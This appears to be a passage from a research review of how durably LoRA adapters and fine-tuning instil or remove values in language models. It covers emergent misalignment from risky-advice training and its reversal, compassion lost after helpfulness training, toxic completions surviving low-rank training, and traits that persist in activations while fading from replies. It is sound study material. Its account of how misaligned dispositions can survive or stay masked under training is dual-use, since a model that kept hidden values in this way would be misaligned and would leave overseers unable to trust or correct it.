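| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.30 → 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.22 | +2.14 | −0.32 → 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.06 | +0.83 | 0.67 → 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | +1.05 | +1.06 | 0.62 → 0.55 |

Average agreement rose only from 0.32 to 0.34. Instruction tuning changed the reply profiles in a similar direction in every pair (the average cosine between pairs was 0.78), but that direction was almost unrelated to the change in the questionnaire profiles (average cosine −0.10). After tuning, the intended value explained 61% of the variation on the original items, up from 42%, but no more of it than before on the rewritten ones. The tuned models had apparently become more responsive to items whose purpose is obvious.

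The study tested no adapters, but it shows that training can raise survey scores without a matching change in the replies a model favours. This could happen even more easily with an adapter trained on survey ratings, because the value is almost as explicit in its training statements as in a questionnaire. A drop of two or three points on unseen statements about security is therefore little evidence of what the model would tell the woman with the studio idea. The moral verdicts that Nie and colleagues collected are better evidence.

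A cheap improvement would be to score the same replies with and without the adapter:

$$\Delta(y) = \log P_{\text{adapted}}(y\mid s) - \log P_{\text{original}}(y\mid s)$$

Each reply is then its own baseline, which removes most of the effect of length. A control adapter would show how much of the change comes from training itself.

Some trained changes carry over to new formats. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models only on conversations in which the model played an ordinary person seeing a counsellor. The models still chose the trained belief more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting. Those trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often. In 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, the behavioural effects also appeared without fine-tuning, which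 suggests that they follow from the belief and aren't a by-product of training. This is evidence about fine-tuning in general, and about beliefs rather than values.

The same models were 9 to 14 points more likely to give up after hearing that an answer was wrong, so a trained belief can also change how a model responds to pressure. An equivalent test for a value adapter needs a recommendation that the model can reverse. A user could repeatedly object to the advice to resign, without adding facts, and the researcher would count how often the model gives in with and without the adapter. Models with the character adapters kept their manner when told to drop it, but that test didn't include a recommendation they could reverse.

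### Risky advice, safe advice, risky advice again

Further training is a harder test because it changes the weights. *An Emergent Mirage* describes a direct test of whether emergent misalignment persists under it. The data were 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky and a safe answer. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with adapters of rank 1 or rank 32, went through three phases of training, either on risky, then safe, then risky answers, or on safe, then risky, then safe answers. At intervals, it answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

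Misalignment rose sharply in the first risky phase. It dropped after only 40 examples in the safe phase, less than 1% of the data, and did not return in a second risky phase. A small amount of safe data seemed to both reverse the misalignment and prevent its return.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, a second risky phase did make the model misaligned again. The paper is less clear about how quickly the model recovered. According to the abstract, the rapid realignment largely disappeared with matched lengths, whereas the main text emphasizes that misalignment could return.

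The researchers also looked for a sign of misalignment inside the adapter. Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had linked its onset to a sudden turn in the path of the adapter's weights. If $v_t$ is an adapter vector at step $t$, one can measure the turn as

$$\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\big)$$

which is −1 on a straight path and +1 when training doubles back. A spike appeared around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment, and later phases had many peaks. Nor did the researchers see a strong signal on a standard set of harmful requests.

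They conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle and that existing demonstrations may overstate its robustness. The finding about length is convincing and also matters for value training, since the first adapters in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study picked up the length of their training answers too. The word "brittle" is harder to accept, because if a second risky phase can undo the safe phase, the safe behaviour was just as easy to reverse as the risky behaviour, and neither seems deeply learned. The evidence is also limited to plots for one model and mostly one dataset. With 400 answers per measurement, a misalignment rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and more if answers to the same question resemble each other.

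### Compassion after ordinary fine-tuning

A model is much more likely to lose a trained value by accident, when someone fine-tunes it on unrelated material, than because someone deliberately trains the value adapter in reverse. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested accidental loss with compassion for animals. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned compassion from 3,000 synthetic texts through a rank-16 adapter, and trained it further, again with rank-16 adapters, on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or programming. A Gemini model then judged the answers to 30 English questions in which animals' interests were at stake.

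| Further training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Helpfulness, SFT | 35.7% |
| Programming, SFT | 65.2% |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning | 15.4% |
| Programming, reinforcement learning | 30.3% |

Supervised training on code did not measurably lower the score, while training on helpfulness lowered it by about two fifths. Helpfulness training also did more damage than code training when the model was tested in other languages, although all the further training was in English. Seawell and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same internal representations for helpfulness data as for moral judgement, and mostly different ones for code. That would fit the overlap argument from the rank-1 example, but they didn't measure any representations.

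Part of the drop may have occurred because the helpfulness-trained model became worse at answering questions in general, since the helpfulness data had known quality problems. On the benchmark's control questions, this model scored 22%, compared with 56% before the further training and 78% after the code training. With reinforcement learning, which used different helpfulness data, compassion fell after both kinds of training and again fell more after helpfulness training than after code training. However, the two reinforcement learning runs also used different reward models.

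The results on general moral reasoning are too unstable to rely on. On the 67 English questions of a second benchmark, the code-trained model led by 25.5 points in one run and by 2.8 points in another.

All the conditions start from the compassion-trained model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the first adapter had increased compassion. If Llama would have scored 35% before the compassion training, the helpfulness training removed the entire gain, whereas a starting score of 10% would mean that about half of it remained.

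*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar test, in which compassion training at rank 128 was followed by training on about 4,500 general instruction examples. In one group of experiments, adding reinforcement learning from a model's feedback did not affect the results, so reinforcement learning doesn't always do the damage that Seawell and colleagues found.

### Low ranks and toxic completions

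The old value may also persist after fine-tuning. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, tried to train toxic language out of Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, an older open model. They had each model complete sentences about gender and sexuality, picked out the toxic completions, and had an instruction-tuned model write five harmless alternatives for each. Then they trained the original model on the alternatives, using either adapters of rank 2 to 64 or full fine-tuning.

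Full fine-tuning removed most of the toxic completions, but low-rank adapters left most of them in place. Adapters of higher rank came closer to full fine-tuning. The adapted models' word probabilities also stayed closer to the original model's, especially at lower ranks. Das and colleagues warn that a low-rank adapter can give "a false sense of alignment".

That warning was reasonable in 2024, but later work on training settings weakens it considerably. The paper gives one learning rate for these runs, $5\times10^{-5}$. If LoRA used it too, it probably learned far too slowly compared with full fine-tuning, because LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times higher. The batch size was also 256, and large batches put LoRA at a disadvantage. Each setting was run once, for a single pass over the training data.

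Even the effect of rank may have come from step size. The paper gives the update as $W_0 + AB$, without dividing by the rank. If the training followed that formula, the first steps under Adam would grow in proportion to the rank, and the rank-64 adapter's first steps would be 32 times as large as the rank-2 adapter's. The low-rank models may have stayed toxic because training had changed them very little.

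The same study reports that low ranks widened accuracy gaps between groups in text classification, though the groups were positive and negative texts, not groups of people. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024), from the same month, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It found that LoRA did not consistently make fairness worse and that rank had little effect.

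### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They searched for the best learning rate for each method separately and put adapters on every module. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or instructions with answers. In the table, "Learned" is the best score on new programming or mathematics problems, and "Kept" is the average score on three tests of common sense and school science after long training. All LoRA figures are for rank 256 except the one marked.

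| Training data | Learned: LoRA | Learned: full | Kept: LoRA | Kept: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Code, instructions | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% (rank 64) | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

LoRA learned clearly less than full fine-tuning from raw text. It nearly matched full fine-tuning when trained on instructions, but for code it did so only at the highest rank. At rank 16, it reached 35.8% on code after four passes through the data. LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning after training on code, but barely less after training on mathematics.

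The finding in "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning is weak evidence about value adapters, which can be trained on far less data. Thinking Machines Lab later found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning until the data exceed the adapter's capacity. The raw text in the earlier paper had about 30 times as many tokens as the rank-256 adapter has parameters. Its programming instructions came to 73 million tokens, over a thousand times the estimated amount of paired advice used for each value in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study.

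The second half has held up better, with limits. Shuttleworth and colleagues confirmed it for models that had learned their tasks equally well, except at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that models trained with ordinary LoRA still lose substantial ability outside the training subject, and that penalising changes to the weights that old abilities depend on recovers about 4 percentage points.

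Forgetting less is an advantage when the old behaviour is worth keeping, but a drawback when the aim is to remove it, as with toxic completions. These tests of forgetting measured common sense and science, however, and a model could keep all its scientific knowledge while losing its tendency to favour security.

### Removable, reversible and masked

People sometimes claim that LoRA leaves the original model intact underneath. They may mean that the change can be removed, that it can be reversed, or that it only masks the old disposition. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

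A change is removable if the owner can take it out of the weights. An adapter passes this test by construction, because its owner can subtract the update again. It is a fact about files. Full fine-tuning passes too, if someone has kept a copy of the original model. Removal becomes less useful once training has continued on a merged model. Suppose an update $\Delta_1$ teaches self-direction and a later one, $\Delta_2$, teaches customer service. Then

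$$(W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2) - \Delta_1 = W + \Delta_2$$

is a model that nobody has trained or tested, since $\Delta_2$ was learned with $\Delta_1$ in place.

A change is reversible if further training undoes its effect on behaviour. The three-phase experiment and the compassion study concern reversibility. The useful measure is how much training it takes to undo the effect, compared with a control.

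A change masks the old disposition if that disposition is still present in the network while the adapter is running. Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee this, because the network computes with the sum of those weights and the adapter's update. For example, if a single weight is 0.8 and the adapter adds −0.8, the output is zero for every input. Nothing of the old behaviour is left in the running model, but deleting the adapter restores it completely. In a large matrix, a rank-$r$ update can delete at most $r$ directions, but those may be the ones the disposition depends on.

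For skills, there is good evidence that an adapter can mask an ability while leaving it mostly intact. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters on mathematics problems paired with worked solutions to other problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then compressed the adapter by storing it more coarsely, without retraining, and accuracy rose to 82.9%.

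Much of the recovery came from shrinking the update. David and colleagues explain this with an approximation. If an adapter at strength $c$ changes performance by about

$$c\,g - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2h$$

with $g$ and $h$ positive, it helps up to $c = 2g/h$ and does harm beyond that. Full strength can lie far past this point. The damage was also concentrated in the adapter's strongest directions.

Scaling down an adapter is a poor way to test whether the model's old values remain. With a self-direction adapter at a tenth of its strength, the model will give cautious advice again because it is almost the original model. A better test is to keep the adapter at full strength and look for the old disposition in another way, such as by measuring activations.

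*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) shows that a trait can fade faster from a model's replies than from its activations. The experiment used subliminal learning to pass a trait through ten generations of models. The share of replies that expressed the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. Over the same generations, the reading from an activation probe fell by only 11 to 18% of the original teacher's value, and in the tenth it was still positive on every prompt. A modest drop in a model's leaning toward a trait can cause a large drop in how often it expresses the trait, so these results don't prove that something was hiding it.

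Retraining is another way to test whether the earlier values were only masked. Suppose a researcher trains the self-direction model back towards security and finds that 50 examples are enough. This would suggest masking only if a comparison model that gave the same ratings and advice, but had never leaned towards security, needed many more. Eliciting security values with a prompt is weaker evidence of masking, because an instruction-tuned model can speak for almost any value on request.

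### Models never instruction-tuned

The toxicity, forgetting and compassion studies all trained base models, so their results don't depend on earlier training as an assistant. They show that adapters can change base models and that later training can weaken the change. None of the studies trained the same value into both a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so they don't show which one retains the value better.

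The order of training probably matters. A value taught to a base model usually has to persist through later instruction tuning, and training on the 5,000 helpfulness examples in the compassion study was a small version of that. Instruction tuning also moved the reply profiles of four models in similar directions, which could strengthen some taught values and weaken others. One experiment that needs little compute is to train a self-direction adapter on a base model, then attach it to the instruction-tuned version, whose matrices have the same shape. If the advice still shifted towards self-direction, the adapter would be acting on something that instruction tuning had left in place.
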